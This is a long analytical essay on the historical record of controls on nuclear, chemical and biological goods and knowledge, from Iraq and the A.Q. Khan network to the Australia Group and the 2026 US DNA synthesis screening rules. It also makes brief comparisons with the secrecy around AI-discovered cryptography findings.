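| Weapons design | Design information | Cleared staff in a few states | Since the 1940s, with leaks | Vetting, and slower research | Still in force |
| AI cryptography findings | Methods, and reportedly new research | A few AI companies and the American government | Reportedly since October 2026 | Lost research time | Still in force |

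Knowledge is easier to control when few people hold it, but that was not enough in the H5N1 case. Fouchier and Kawaoka wanted to publish, and health officials around the world legitimately needed their findings. Weapons designers accept secrecy as a condition of their jobs, and hardly anyone outside needs their designs for a peaceful purpose. The encryption controls had neither advantage, yet they lasted more than two decades because, like controls on goods, they worked through a few large companies with products to sell.

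Whether governments can control knowledge seems to depend mostly on how easily outsiders can discover it for themselves. Hansen needed only public sources and patience, whereas a state that wants laser enrichment may have to spend billions. Tacit knowledge also stays scarce because it is hard for outsiders to acquire on their own.

The AI findings are written mathematics, so anyone who obtains them can copy them. But for now, few companies have models capable of producing them, and those companies are cooperating with the government. The secrecy is also meant only to protect people until they have moved to newer encryption. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, and many other organisations will surely take longer. Yet Geo News cites estimates that Chinese models are only about 90 days behind American ones. If that is right, Chinese developers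 could match the American models of October 2026 by January 2027. Their models might not find the same weaknesses, but a pause at American companies would not stop anyone from using them to look.

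## The record of controls on nuclear goods

In 1991, after the Gulf War, international inspectors discovered that Iraq had spent most of the previous decade working secretly on nuclear weapons. Iraq belonged to the NPT and had accepted IAEA safeguards, and Western companies had legally sold it much of the equipment for this work. About twelve years later, investigators exposed the network through which Abdul Qadeer Khan had sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. These are the two best-known failures of controls on nuclear goods, and neither had a single cause.

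### Iraq before 1991

After Israel bombed an Iraqi research reactor in June 1981, Iraq turned to enriching uranium in secret. Its main method separated isotopes with large electromagnets. The United States had used this method during the Second World War, dropped it as inefficient, and later declassified much of the information about it. Iraq therefore had no controls on the knowledge to evade. Few people expected another country to revive the method, so suppliers had little reason to suspect orders for the equipment.

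Iraq also tried gas centrifuges, in a programme that began in 1987 with the help of German engineers (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008, *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*). Some of the engineers had worked for a contractor of URENCO and brought classified designs with them. German law already prohibited this, but nobody was watching what former contractors did abroad. A German court convicted one of the engineers, Karl-Heinz Schaab, of treason in 1999, eight years after the programme ended.

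Iraq bought machine tools in Europe to make centrifuge parts. Nuclear controls usually did not apply, because there was no dual-use list yet. Some governments could have stopped the sales under other rules and chose not to. In 1987 a company under Iraqi control bought Matrix Churchill, a British maker of machine tools. Matrix Churchill's managing director was an informant for British intelligence, and intelligence reports linked the company's exports to Iraqi weapons factories. Despite this information, British ministers wanted the trade and went on approving the exports.

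Safeguards were weak too. IAEA inspectors regularly visited Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear research centre, but went only to buildings where Iraq had declared nuclear material. Iraqi scientists were doing secret work in other buildings on the site.

The discovery gave the Nuclear Suppliers Group the momentum to adopt its dual-use list in 1992, according to *Multilateral Nuclear Export Controls After the A.Q. Khan Network* (Blackford, 2005). The list closed the clearest gap, but it could not stop a minister from approving a sale or an engineer from giving advice. Officials also rarely checked where dual-use goods ended up. Blackford notes that as late as 2000, the United States was the only country that regularly inspected licensed goods after delivery.

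Controls had some effect on Iraq before the 1991 Gulf War. In March 1990 British and American customs officers intercepted electrical components at Heathrow that could have gone into nuclear detonators. But the programme was still running when Iraq invaded Kuwait that August, and it took the war and years of intrusive inspections to end it.

### How Pakistan got its centrifuges

Khan's career began with a failure to protect knowledge. In the early 1970s he worked for a Dutch laboratory that did contract work for URENCO's Dutch partner, and in 1974 he worked at the partner itself, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Tracking the technology*. Dutch officials had cleared him only for limited access, but colleagues ignored that limit and gave him classified documents to translate. He returned to Pakistan at the end of 1975. In 1983 a Dutch court sentenced him in his absence to four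 years in prison, but an appeals court overturned the verdict because prosecutors had not properly served the summons.

Pakistan could not make most of the parts it needed to enrich uranium, so it set up a procurement network and sent buyers to its embassies. It may have concentrated on enrichment because the United States was pressing other countries not to help it with reprocessing. If so, restricting reprocessing goods worked, but Pakistan responded by buying enrichment goods instead.

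The buyers exploited a control list that included little detail on components. A Dutch company sold Pakistan thousands of steel tubes for centrifuges against officials' advice, because the tubes were not listed and so did not need a licence. A British company sold it specialised power supplies until a member of Parliament asked about them in 1978, and the government then controlled their export. The Zangger Committee added detailed centrifuge entries only in 1984, after Pakistan had been enriching uranium for several years.

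### Khan as a supplier

By the late 1980s Khan was selling the kinds of goods he had earlier learned to buy. Iran was a customer from 1987, and North Korea and Libya followed in the 1990s. How much successive Pakistani governments knew is still disputed, but whatever they knew, no international rule prevented the sales. Pakistan had not joined the NPT or any of the regimes, and Blackford points out that before Resolution 1540 it had no explicit international commitment to control its exports.

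The network used countries whose controls had different weaknesses. In Malaysia, the company SCOPE made thousands of aluminium centrifuge parts for Libya, about 15 per cent of all the components that the network planned to deliver there. Malaysian police concluded that the company had broken no law, since the national licensing act did not cover the parts. They also argued that the NPT did not list them. Blackford thinks no member of the Zangger Committee could plausibly have said that, but Malaysia was not a member, and the treaty itself contains no list. The network also moved goods from one ship to another in the United Arab Emirates, which had little clear duty to examine cargo in transit.

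A South African workshop built equipment for Libya's enrichment plant even though South Africa belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group and had the Additional Protocol in force. The protocol widens the IAEA's inspection powers and requires states to report exports of trigger-list items. Blackford doubted that South African controls could have detected even major transfers. People and companies from European members of the group also took part. The network evaded their governments' licensing systems by hiding the real end user behind traders in third countries.

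Iran and Libya both came close to acquiring production-scale enrichment plants before other governments responded. Both were under full IAEA safeguards at the time, though neither had the Additional Protocol in force.

Montgomery recounts in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies* that American and British intelligence agencies had known about the Libyan shipments since 2000. They had infiltrated the network so thoroughly that they could follow parts from the factory to a German-owned ship, the BBC China, which authorities diverted and searched in October 2003. Two months later Libya announced that it would give up its weapons programmes. The items it handed over included documents describing a nuclear weapon, which a customs search for centrifuge parts would probably have missed.

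The network could reuse the stolen designs for every customer, but it had to ship each one a new set of parts, and those parts exposed the network. In 2005, after police had arrested many of the suppliers, Blackford warned that the designs and know-how were still in Iran, North Korea and perhaps elsewhere.

### Could Khan's customers have managed without him?

Kemp (2014) argues in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* that a state determined to build centrifuges does not need a supplier like A. Q. Khan. Kemp, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and former State Department adviser, studied the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen of them, including Pakistan and Iran. He also worked out what it takes to make a basic centrifuge and drew on formerly secret American and British government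 studies.

Summaries of his results differ. Jenkins, in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, writes that 13 of the 20 countries that built enrichment facilities did so without outside help, and that several others could have. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports that 14 of 21 programmes acquired centrifuges "using only a minimum of technical and human resources". Both figures come to about two thirds, but they may measure different things, since a country can run a small programme and still get help from abroad.

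Kemp's explanation is that centrifuge technology changed little while other countries' industries improved. Engineers developed the basic centrifuge in the 1960s, when the tools for making it were the best available. By the 1980s such tools were ordinary. He thinks nearly any state could now build a basic centrifuge without foreign assistance or materials that export controls could realistically cover, and that a small secret plant would be very hard to detect. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, he says existing policies would not have stopped the historical cases.

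He therefore wants governments to turn to motives, by reducing the threats that make states want nuclear weapons and strengthening the social norms that would make a leader a villain for seeking them. He would still keep export controls. He accepts that they hold back better centrifuges and other routes to the bomb, and that they hinder states that are bad at running research. Libya was one such state, and Iraq may have been another.

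The difficulty with this argument is that Kemp's examples of success include Italy and Sweden, which had strong engineering industries and never built a weapon. The states that wanted centrifuges for weapons, or that other governments suspected of wanting them for that purpose, mostly turned to foreign suppliers. Pakistan, Iran and North Korea "did not have the indigenous abilities to make gas centrifuges", according to the abstract of *Gas Centrifuges and Nuclear Proliferation*, an earlier presentation that credits their progress to illicit procurement. In *Future World of Illicit Nuclear Trade*, Albright, Stricker and Wood (2013) count roughly two dozen countries that pursued or obtained nuclear weapons in the previous fifty years, and find that foreign supplies were important to almost all of them.

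But buying something doesn't show that a country couldn't have made it. Kemp reports that Pakistan took six years to complete its version of Khan's design, while countries that developed simpler centrifuges at home took two years on average. Montgomery relies heavily on this comparison. Khan's plans were incomplete and inaccurate, and described a complicated machine that URENCO had already abandoned. Pakistani engineers had been planning something simpler and had to change course when Khan arrived, so in this account the stolen knowledge slowed Pakistan down.

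The comparison is not quite fair, because Pakistan had a weaker industrial base than most of the countries behind the two-year average and would probably have been slower with any design. Building a working centrifuge is also much easier than building an enrichment plant, which needs thousands of them running together for months. Kemp's critics still have to explain how so many small teams succeeded, and Kemp has to explain why Pakistan, Iraq, Iran, Libya and North Korea all bought abroad if building at home was quick and hard to detect. Their governments may not have known this, or their managers may have trusted a foreign blueprint more than their own engineers. Khan also had an obvious interest in promoting the design that made him important. If governments bought out of ignorance, Kemp's article could weaken controls a little, but if they bought because they couldn't organise the research,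 controls will keep hindering the states that have the most trouble without imports.

### Delay and exposure

Defenders of export controls today usually argue that the controls delay nuclear programmes, make them more expensive and give intelligence services something to find, not that they make proliferation impossible. Spector and Murauskaite (2014), in *Countering Nuclear Commodity Smuggling*, write that restrictions on transfers are "widely credited with slowing" the programmes that worry other governments. This is a fair description of expert opinion, but it doesn't measure how much the restrictions slowed those programmes.

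Blackford makes the case better by asking why Iran and Libya needed Khan. If controls had done nothing, they could have ordered the equipment from established companies, with warranties and engineers to install it. The traditional suppliers had not exported a complete enrichment or reprocessing plant since the 1970s. Libya had to rely on a black-market seller that coordinated workshops on several continents. By the time of the BBC China seizure, Libya had spent years and a good deal of money without getting a working plant. According to Jenkins, who mostly agrees with Kemp, Kemp also accepts that controls force states to develop centrifuges at home and spend time on the problems that inevitably arise.

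Measuring the delay is harder because it requires knowing how quickly Libya would have progressed with free access to suppliers. Libya also managed the programme poorly and, as Montgomery notes, may have wanted it partly as a bargaining chip, so the programme might have failed even with the best equipment.

The evidence that controls help expose weapons programmes is stronger, because there are records of who noticed what. Khan's customers all used the same parts, which Montgomery says gave governments a set of warning signs. Discovering the supply network exposed Pakistan's programme and some of the network's customers' plans. Knowledge of the machines later helped whoever sabotaged Iran's enrichment plant with the Stuxnet computer virus. Albright and colleagues want governments to use such signs more systematically. Watch lists would let officials recognise a suspicious combination of orders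 even if each looked innocent, and companies would report odd enquiries.

These two benefits can conflict. Controls expose a programme only while it is still trying to buy goods. If Kemp is right about how easy it is to build a basic centrifuge, a perfectly enforced embargo might persuade a government to build one itself, which might take less time and leave fewer traces. Intelligence agencies may therefore learn most from controls that buyers believe they can get around.

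Watching shipments also delays action against them. The United States and Britain knew about the Libyan shipments for about three years before they acted. They learned a great deal in that time, and Libya never got its plant, but the network kept operating. A government that values export controls for the information they provide will always be tempted to let one more shipment through.

### North Korea and Iran

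North Korea had bought a better centrifuge design from Khan than the one Iran and Libya first worked with. In 2003 Germany refused to let a company sell it aluminium tubing. The tubing was not strong enough to be on the dual-use list, but German officials concluded that North Korea would use it for centrifuge casings. Blackford cites the refusal as proof of the value of catch-all controls. The exporter shipped the tubing anyway, and officials had to find the ship and have the cargo unloaded in Egypt.

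Montgomery thinks the order was key intelligence that governments could have used better. North Korea quickly moved to making the parts itself, probably by 2009, and in November 2010 it showed a visiting American scientist a hall with what it said were 2,000 centrifuges. Stopping the tubing delayed North Korea's centrifuge program by a few years at best. It had no effect on the country's first nuclear test, in 2006, which used plutonium.

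Once a country can make its own centrifuges, it needs far fewer imports that export controls could block. In 2013 Kemp and another analyst, Joshua Pollack, searched North Korean scientific articles, patents and propaganda and found signs that the country was manufacturing centrifuge-related technology at home, Quartz reported. Pollack warned that outsiders could not reliably detect any expansion. In September 2024 North Korean state media published photographs of Kim Jong Un in a large centrifuge hall. A few months earlier, Russia had vetoed the renewal of the UN expert panel that investigated North Korea's procurement, so less information about seizures is now public, at a time when it would be most useful.

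Iran continued to buy abroad for longer. The study by Albright and colleagues includes photographs of Iran's centrifuge plant with pressure gauges made by MKS, an American company. The gauges reached Iran even though the United States has one of the strictest licensing systems in the world. In 2016 a court in Boston sentenced Sihai Cheng, a Chinese citizen, to nine years in prison for his part in supplying Iran with more than a thousand of them through China. The case was both a success and a failure for the controls, because investigators identified the supplier and the route, but by then the gauges had been in use in an enrichment plant for years.

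Iran recognised that the first centrifuge design it bought from Khan was poor, but according to Montgomery it did not test a centrifuge based on a new design until 2009, 22 years after its first deal with Khan's network. It later built several better models. In 2021 it stopped letting the IAEA monitor its centrifuge production. By June 2025 the agency estimated that Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which is close to weapons grade. That month Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants.

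Iran had not built a weapon by the time of those strikes, 38 years after its first purchase. Controls probably account for some of that time. But Iran also suspended parts of its programme, negotiated limits on it in 2015, and lost equipment and scientists to sabotage and assassination. Its leaders may also have wanted the ability to build a bomb more than the bomb itself. Any estimate of how much each of these causes contributed would be a guess.

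### What the statistical studies find

Statistical studies can help answer questions that single cases can't, because they compare many countries over many years. Researchers usually treat each country in each year as one observation. They then test whether countries that had received nuclear help were more likely to start a weapons programme or get a weapon, after allowing for differences such as wealth and military threats.

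The political scientist Nicholas Miller summarises the main results in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017). Matthew Kroenig found that sensitive assistance, meaning help with enrichment, reprocessing or weapons design, makes proliferation more likely. He identified at least fourteen such transfers between 1958 and 2002. Matthew Fuhrmann found that countries with more agreements for peaceful nuclear cooperation were more likely to pursue or acquire weapons. Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow found a similar link with technical aid from the IAEA when that aid concerned the nuclear fuel cycle.

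If these results reflect cause and effect, they support controls on both goods and knowledge, because cooperation usually includes training as well as equipment. They also suggest that peaceful help, which Atoms for Peace promoted, increases the risk the programme was supposed to contain. But governments do not give nuclear help at random. A country already thinking about a bomb has a reason to ask for a reactor and training, and a supplier may be more willing to help a friend with dangerous neighbours. Either would produce the same pattern even if the help made no difference. Controlling statistically for military threats reduces this problem but does not remove it, because no dataset records leaders' private intentions.

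Nuclear assistance may also do little for the recipient. Montgomery argues that the countries that seek assistance are often the least able to use it, and that Kroenig's fourteen transfers had limited success.

Miller asked the narrower question of whether countries that generate nuclear power, or are building reactors to do so, are more likely to seek nuclear weapons. He found that they were not significantly more likely to seek them. Among countries with a weapons programme, those with nuclear power were not significantly more likely to succeed. This surprised people who had assumed since 1946 that the same industry produces nuclear power and bombs.

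Miller accepts that nuclear power gives a state more technical capacity, but he thinks politics offsets this in two ways. An energy programme attracts attention because it involves regular purchases from foreign companies, obvious sites for intelligence agencies to watch, and usually safeguards. It also makes sanctions more painful, since a country that depends on its reactors has more to lose. Officials created many of these restraints because they feared nuclear power would lead to weapons, so he calls that belief at least partly a "self-defeating prophecy". His result is therefore poor evidence for relaxing controls. If safeguards and supplier pressure are why reactors rarely lead to bombs, reactors without them might be more dangerous.

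With so few cases, "not significantly more likely" is also weaker evidence than it sounds. Suppose that twenty countries had run weapons programmes, ten with nuclear power and ten without, and that six of the first group and four of the second had succeeded. The difference between 60 and 40 per cent would matter a great deal to policy, but it would not be statistically significant. Even if nuclear power made no difference, a gap at least that large, in either direction, would occur by chance about 66 per cent of the time. These numbers are invented, but the real ones are about as small, so Miller's finding is stronger evidence against a very strong link than against a moderate one.

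The two sets of results are compatible because enrichment and reprocessing technology brings a state close to fissile material, whereas a safeguarded power reactor running on imported fuel mostly gives it trained people and a strong reason not to offend its supplier. This fits suppliers' long-standing practice of selling reactors but withholding enrichment plants. McGoldrick likewise observed that most nuclear-armed states got their arsenals through military programmes, illegal purchases and deliberate help from states that already had weapons.

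### Nine instead of twenty-five

In March 1963 President Kennedy said he feared that in the 1970s a president might face a world with 15, 20 or 25 nuclear-armed countries. More than sixty years later there are nine. People often cite the difference as evidence that nonproliferation policy has worked, and give export controls part of the credit.

The dates weaken that argument. By the end of 1974 only seven countries had nuclear explosives: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, China, Israel and India. The Zangger Committee had published its first trigger list that September, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group had not yet met. Most of the difference between the number of nuclear states Kennedy had feared and the actual number therefore arose before the regimes controlled any exports. American secrecy and Western restrictions on trade with the Soviet bloc already existed, but many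 of the countries people worried about were American allies or neutral states with advanced industries.

Kennedy's was also the most alarming forecast available. Earlier the same year, the Defense Department had predicted that eight more countries would get the bomb, for a total of twelve (Knox and Squassoni 2021). Its analysts expected others to hold back because of the cost, the lack of a military need, legal restrictions, international repercussions, moral pressure and the hope that nuclear weapons would not spread. They did not list trouble buying equipment, though it would add to the cost. The actual total of nine is a fairly modest success compared with the department's forecast.

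The record since 1974 looks better for the regimes. Seven countries got nuclear explosives in the 29 years to 1974, about one every four years. Only Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea have done so in the 52 years since, about one every seventeen years, and South Africa later dismantled its weapons. *The threat of nuclear proliferation*, which updates a table by the political scientist Jacques Hymans, shows a similar change. All the dedicated weapons projects that began before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Only three of the ten that began later did, although the technology was better understood by then.

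Export controls would explain that slowdown, but so would several other changes at about the same time. The NPT opened for signature in 1968, and a member that wanted a bomb then had to break the treaty or leave it. The United States put heavy pressure on allies such as South Korea and Taiwan to give up their programmes. The early countries to try included the world's leading scientific powers, while later ones included Libya and Iraq, whose governments, on Kemp's evidence, could not run a large research project well. Weaker countries like these would fail more often even without export controls.

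Many countries that considered nuclear weapons never tried very hard to build them. Montgomery lists Japan, Switzerland, Sweden, Australia and West Germany among those that explored the idea, and Brazil and Argentina among those that went somewhat further, and thinks a lack of motive did much to stop them. Export controls deserve some credit when a government wanted a bomb, tried to buy what it needed and could not finish, but little when it didn't want one. Libya comes closest to the first case, though it gave up its program as part of a deal.

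## The record of controls on chemical and biological goods

Between 1983 and 1988 Iraq used about 2,500 tons of mustard gas and nerve agents against Iranian troops, Kurdish rebels and civilians. The figure comes from Iraq's later declarations to UN inspectors, which Wilson Center's *Part I* summarises. Foreign companies supplied most of the ingredients, and almost no laws restricted these sales in the first years. Governments began to restrict the trade in 1984, halfway through the war, so Iraq's purchases can be compared before and after controls.

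### Iraq's suppliers

In the early 1980s Iraq could make neither the precursor chemicals nor the processing equipment for chemical weapons (United Nations, 2006). It ran the programme behind a state pesticide company, a plausible cover because pesticide makers buy similar chemicals and equipment. Iraq's chemical, biological and missile programmes had more than 200 foreign suppliers, according to *Iraq's procurement for its weapons of mass destruction programmes* (2005), a study by UNMOVIC, the second UN commission to inspect Iraq. About 95 per cent of the precursors came from abroad. Only some of the suppliers knew what they were helping to make.

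*Chemical Weapons Proliferation* (Zanders, 1990) recounts that a Belgian subsidiary of Phillips Petroleum delivered 500 tons of a mustard gas ingredient in 1983, through a Dutch firm whose papers listed Baghdad as the destination. Belgium did not control chemical exports at the time, and Iraq said the chemical was for agriculture. The company stopped selling it in 1984, before any law required it to. Belgium then restricted the chemical, but in 1986 a minister mistook its abbreviation for that of another compound and wrote that exporters did not need a licence.

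Iraq acquired its know-how separately. The Wilson Center's *Part II* credits Egyptian scientists, whose country had used chemical weapons in Yemen in the 1960s, with helping the Iraqis advance rapidly. Many of Iraq's chemical weapons scientists had also earned doctorates at the Chemical Warfare Academy in Moscow. Western licensing officers had no control over either source of expertise, but they could restrict exports of the chemicals, which Iraq used by the ton and had to keep buying.

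### The first lists, and Rabta

In March 1984, UN investigators confirmed that Iraq had used chemical weapons. That same month, American officials intercepted a shipment to Iraq of a nerve agent precursor that did not need an export licence, and by the end of the month they had banned exports of five chemicals to both Iraq and Iran. Other Western governments drew up their own lists, and buyers exploited the differences between them, so Australia called the first meeting of what became the Australia Group. The members agreed to control eight chemicals and sent chemical companies a longer warning list, asking them to report suspicious enquiries.

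Enforcement was weak at first. By the end of 1986 West Germany was investigating twelve firms, but it had to drop the charges because the firms had broken no law. Zanders found only one successful prosecution in any member country between 1984 and early 1990, that of a small Dutch trading firm, which paid a fine of 100,000 guilders. Quiet diplomacy was more effective. In one case the United States persuaded the Dutch government to stop a company from building a suspicious pesticide plant in Iran. Iran then approached Swiss and Italian firms, which also withdrew under American pressure.

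In January 1989 the United States publicly accused West German companies of helping Libya build a chemical weapons plant at Rabta. The main contractor, Imhausen-Chemie, had presented the project as a pharmaceutical factory in Hong Kong. German intelligence had told its government about Rabta in June 1987. But the same service had wrongly identified another Libyan site as a chemical weapons plant for more than five years, which may have made ministers slow to act. German law on weapons of war covered complete weapons but not components or know-how. After the scandal, West Germany forbade its citizens to work at Rabta, an unusual attempt to control tacit knowledge directly. In 1990 a German court sentenced the head of Imhausen-Chemie to five years in prison.

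Brockmann credits the affair with significantly strengthening controls. The Australia Group expanded its warning list to 50 chemicals in December 1989. In 1991 members agreed to control all 50 worldwide and added lists of equipment and biological organisms, according to *Australia Group (AG)*, a profile by the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative. The Gulf War had by then given them a second reason to act. The group's guidelines, printed in Australia Group (2005), also address what happened at Rabta. Under them, members should not let anyone defeat the controls by selling a whole plant designed to make a weapons agent or a listed precursor.

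Rabta did produce some mustard gas. In March 1990 American intelligence estimated the amount at up to 30 tons, and German intelligence reported that the Libyans were using makeshift methods that corroded their equipment. When Libya joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2004, it declared about 25 tons. The stock had apparently not grown in fourteen years. Export controls are one possible reason, along with sanctions and the threat of American bombing.

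### Did buying become harder?

The best evidence comes from Iraq, which acknowledged to UN inspectors that the new controls had significantly affected its programmes in the late 1980s by causing shortages of precursors and equipment. Iraq had no obvious reason to give the Australia Group undue credit, although it did have reasons to understate its programmes' progress.

Iraq adapted by buying through brokers and front companies, turning to countries that had no controls yet, and stockpiling more than it needed. According to UNMOVIC's *Iraq's Procurement Activities*, it also tried to buy foreign companies to get their technology. It still obtained more than 1,000 tons of precursors through these longer supply chains, at much greater cost. Zanders describes the scale of Iraq's chemical attacks in 1988, four years after the first controls, as unprecedented. The controls also made the programme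 less reliable, but they came too late and covered too few countries to stop it.

Australia Group members say in the group's *Background Paper* that they cannot establish the effect of their measures "in an absolute manner", but that the measures have clearly raised costs and cut off some sources of supply. They believe that some countries had to use less efficient production methods and that others may have lost interest. They do not name these countries, so outsiders cannot check these claims.

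Later trade suggests that some of the business moved to suppliers outside the Australia Group. Iran Watch's *A History of Iran's Chemical Weapon-Related Efforts* lists entities in China, India and Russia among Iran's main suppliers, and none of these countries belonged to the group in the 1990s. However, the list relies mostly on American sanctions, so it partly reflects whom the United States chose to sanction. Tucker (2008), in *Trafficking Networks for Chemical Weapons Precursors*, concludes that trafficking continued despite much better controls, using methods that had not fundamentally changed since the 1980s. His evidence includes the trial of Frans van Anraat, a Dutch middleman convicted by a Dutch court in 2005 over sales to Iraq about two decades earlier.

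Chemical weapons still suit material controls fairly well, because armies need tons of them and factories must make them from a limited set of precursors. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, states declare their stocks and international inspectors check them. In 2023 the inspectors confirmed the destruction of the last declared stockpile, which they could do because they had declared quantities to count. A state can still leave something out of its declaration, as Syria did.

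### Why counting fails in biology

Nuclear accounting works because plutonium, unlike bacteria, does not multiply in storage. A bacterial population that doubles twenty times becomes about a million times larger, so a laboratory can destroy almost all its stock and regrow it from a single vial. An inspector therefore learns very little from balanced records or an empty freezer. Many dangerous organisms also occur in nature or in hospital samples, so no supplier controls access to them all.

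The UN inspectors in Iraq ran into this difficulty. For other weapons they could compare Iraq's declared totals with what they found or saw destroyed, but United Nations (1999) shows that in biology they had to re-examine the whole programme. UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned* describes how Iraq's false statements forced inspectors to move from checking declarations to "investigation and forensic analysis". UNMOVIC (2005) reports a discussion that year in which experts advising the inspectors suggested that monitoring might have to become "quantity independent", with more attention to what a site does and less to how much it holds.

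In biology, equipment is also a weaker sign of how it will be used. In the late 1980s, export controls stopped Iraq from buying fermentation equipment for a dedicated biological weapons plant, which was a success by the group's own standards. But Iraq took most of the equipment it needed from civilian facilities that had bought it earlier for legitimate purposes, and it also used a foreign-built foot-and-mouth vaccine factory. A licensing officer would have had good reason to approve equipment for that factory years earlier.

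Purchases nevertheless helped to expose the programme. Inspectors found packaging from bacterial growth medium, which laboratories use to grow microbes, and traced it to a supplier, who told them how much Iraq had bought. They could not have learned the quantity from the organisms themselves. They used the supplier's figures to press Iraq, which admitted to parts of an offensive biological programme in 1995. Import records can therefore be useful in biology even when an inventory is not, provided a programme buys on a large scale, but a small group might not buy enough of anything to look unusual.

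### The skill that programmes lacked

Few states, and hardly any terrorists, have made effective biological weapons, even though organisms and equipment are widely available. Many did not want to. The political scientist Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Kathleen Vogel, who studies science and security policy, offer another explanation. They argue that the work depends on tacit knowledge, as MacKenzie and Spinardi argue about nuclear weapons design.

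For her 2014 book *Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley interviewed former American and Soviet weapons scientists and studied records of several programmes, including Iraq's. She found that development was slow and expensive and seldom achieved what its sponsors expected, however much they spent. Living organisms are sensitive to how people handle them, so a method that works in one laboratory may fail in another. Success depended on whether a programme let its members share what they learned. The American programme did this comparatively well. The Soviet programme had tens of thousands of staff, but secrecy separated people who could have solved each other's problems. Iraq relied on a small, isolated group with little relevant experience, and its weapons remained crude.

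Vogel interviewed scientists who had worked at a Soviet production plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan. They had detailed written instructions for a weapon that other Soviet facilities had already developed, but it still took them years to reproduce it, with help from experienced people brought in from those facilities. She also studied an American team that announced in 2002 that it had built poliovirus from synthetic DNA. The team had published its methods, but Vogel found that the work depended on laboratory skills that the paper could not fully convey.

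This research helps explain why secret programmes often achieve less than expected. A government that hides a programme from foreign intelligence usually also keeps the programme's parts secret from one another, which slows learning. Export controls may indirectly slow learning further by making buyers more secretive.

This evidence is limited because former weapons scientists have an interest in stressing how difficult their work was, and because bad management or a shortage of money could explain some of the same failures. A skill barrier also doesn't stop people who already have the skill. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001 came from a scientist at the US Army's own biodefence laboratory. Neither export controls nor a lack of tacit knowledge was an obstacle to someone in that position.

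The more serious objection is that these studies cover old programmes. Companies now sell kits, machines and services for work that once took years of training, and AI developers test whether their models can help a novice do the rest. The Federation of American Scientists' *Securing Cell-Free Biomanufacturing as a Strategic National Capability* (2026) refers to "rapidly falling technical barriers" that rules have not kept up with. Vogel and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley counter that new tools require new skills. In a 2018 study of the gene-editing tool CRISPR, they argued that people who considered it easy to use overlooked the expertise of the laboratories using it.

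Both can be right about different steps. A kit may make one procedure trivial but leave a programme stuck at the next, so it matters whether somebody can automate the hardest remaining step or sell a way to do it. Historical cases cannot settle that, but they do suggest that easy steps are poor evidence that the whole task has become easy. Governments would still be unwise to treat the need for skill as a permanent defence, since that need can shrink without anyone deciding to relax a control.

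### Where a file becomes a molecule

DNA synthesis gives governments a point of control that does not depend on counting organisms. A genetic sequence is information, and many dangerous sequences are already public. But a laboratory that wants the physical DNA usually orders it from a company, which can check both the sequence and the customer before making the DNA. The company can refuse an order even after the research has been published, as the disputed H5N1 papers were.

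In outline, screening works like this:

- The provider checks who the customer is and whether the customer belongs to a real institution with a plausible use for the DNA.
- Software compares the ordered sequence with sequences of concern, meaning stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins.
- Trained staff examine any match, because harmless genes can resemble dangerous ones and many laboratories study pathogens legitimately.
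- The staff ask for more information if they need it, then fill the order, refuse it or report it to the authorities.
- The provider keeps a record of the order.

The two checks support each other, since a sequence of concern is less worrying when an established vaccine laboratory orders it than when nobody can identify the buyer. Most of the cost is in the human review. If a provider receives 100,000 orders a year and its software flags 1 per cent, staff must examine 1,000 orders, nearly all of them innocent. A firm that skips this work can deliver faster and charge less, so voluntary screening puts careful companies at a disadvantage.

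Screening of nucleic acid orders began as a voluntary practice. The synthesis of poliovirus in 2002 alarmed policymakers, and by the middle of the decade private groups had developed screening software for companies to use voluntarily, according to Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*. Large providers later agreed on a common protocol, but tests since then have found that coverage is incomplete and that quality varies between providers. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, propose that by 2030 more than 80 per cent of providers should screen both orders and customers. They also want public information to leave malicious buyers unsure which providers are lax, so their plan for controlling materials includes keeping some information secret.

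### The rules in late 2026

The United States first attached conditions to research funding. ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* required recipients of federal life sciences funding to buy synthetic nucleic acids only from providers that screened orders. In May 2025 an executive order directed agencies to revise or replace that framework, and the replacement came on 5 November 2026, fifteen months late.

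NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes a policy that takes full effect in October 2027. Recipients of federal life sciences money must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, only from certified suppliers. The suppliers must verify customers, report orders that raise unresolved concerns, keep records for at least eight years and use screening software tested by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Violators can lose their funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole institution.

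Benchtop DNA synthesisers could have undermined the arrangement, because a laboratory that makes its own DNA does not need to order it. Under the new policy, a machine may run a job only if a verified screener has authorised it, with limited exceptions for offline use. This is stricter than an ordinary export licence because screening software checks each job, while a licensing officer assesses the buyer only once.

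The policy's main weakness is that it applies only to people who take federal money, so a supplier that serves only privately funded laboratories has little reason to pay for screening. A later administration could also rewrite it. 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese account of reporting in the journal *Science*, includes reactions from American specialists. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that NIST would get enough money to carry it out. Kevin Esvelt of MIT hoped the policy would push companies to screen all their customers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that it applies only to new machines, not to those already in use. She considers screening only one tool among many, and wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would also help against natural outbreaks.

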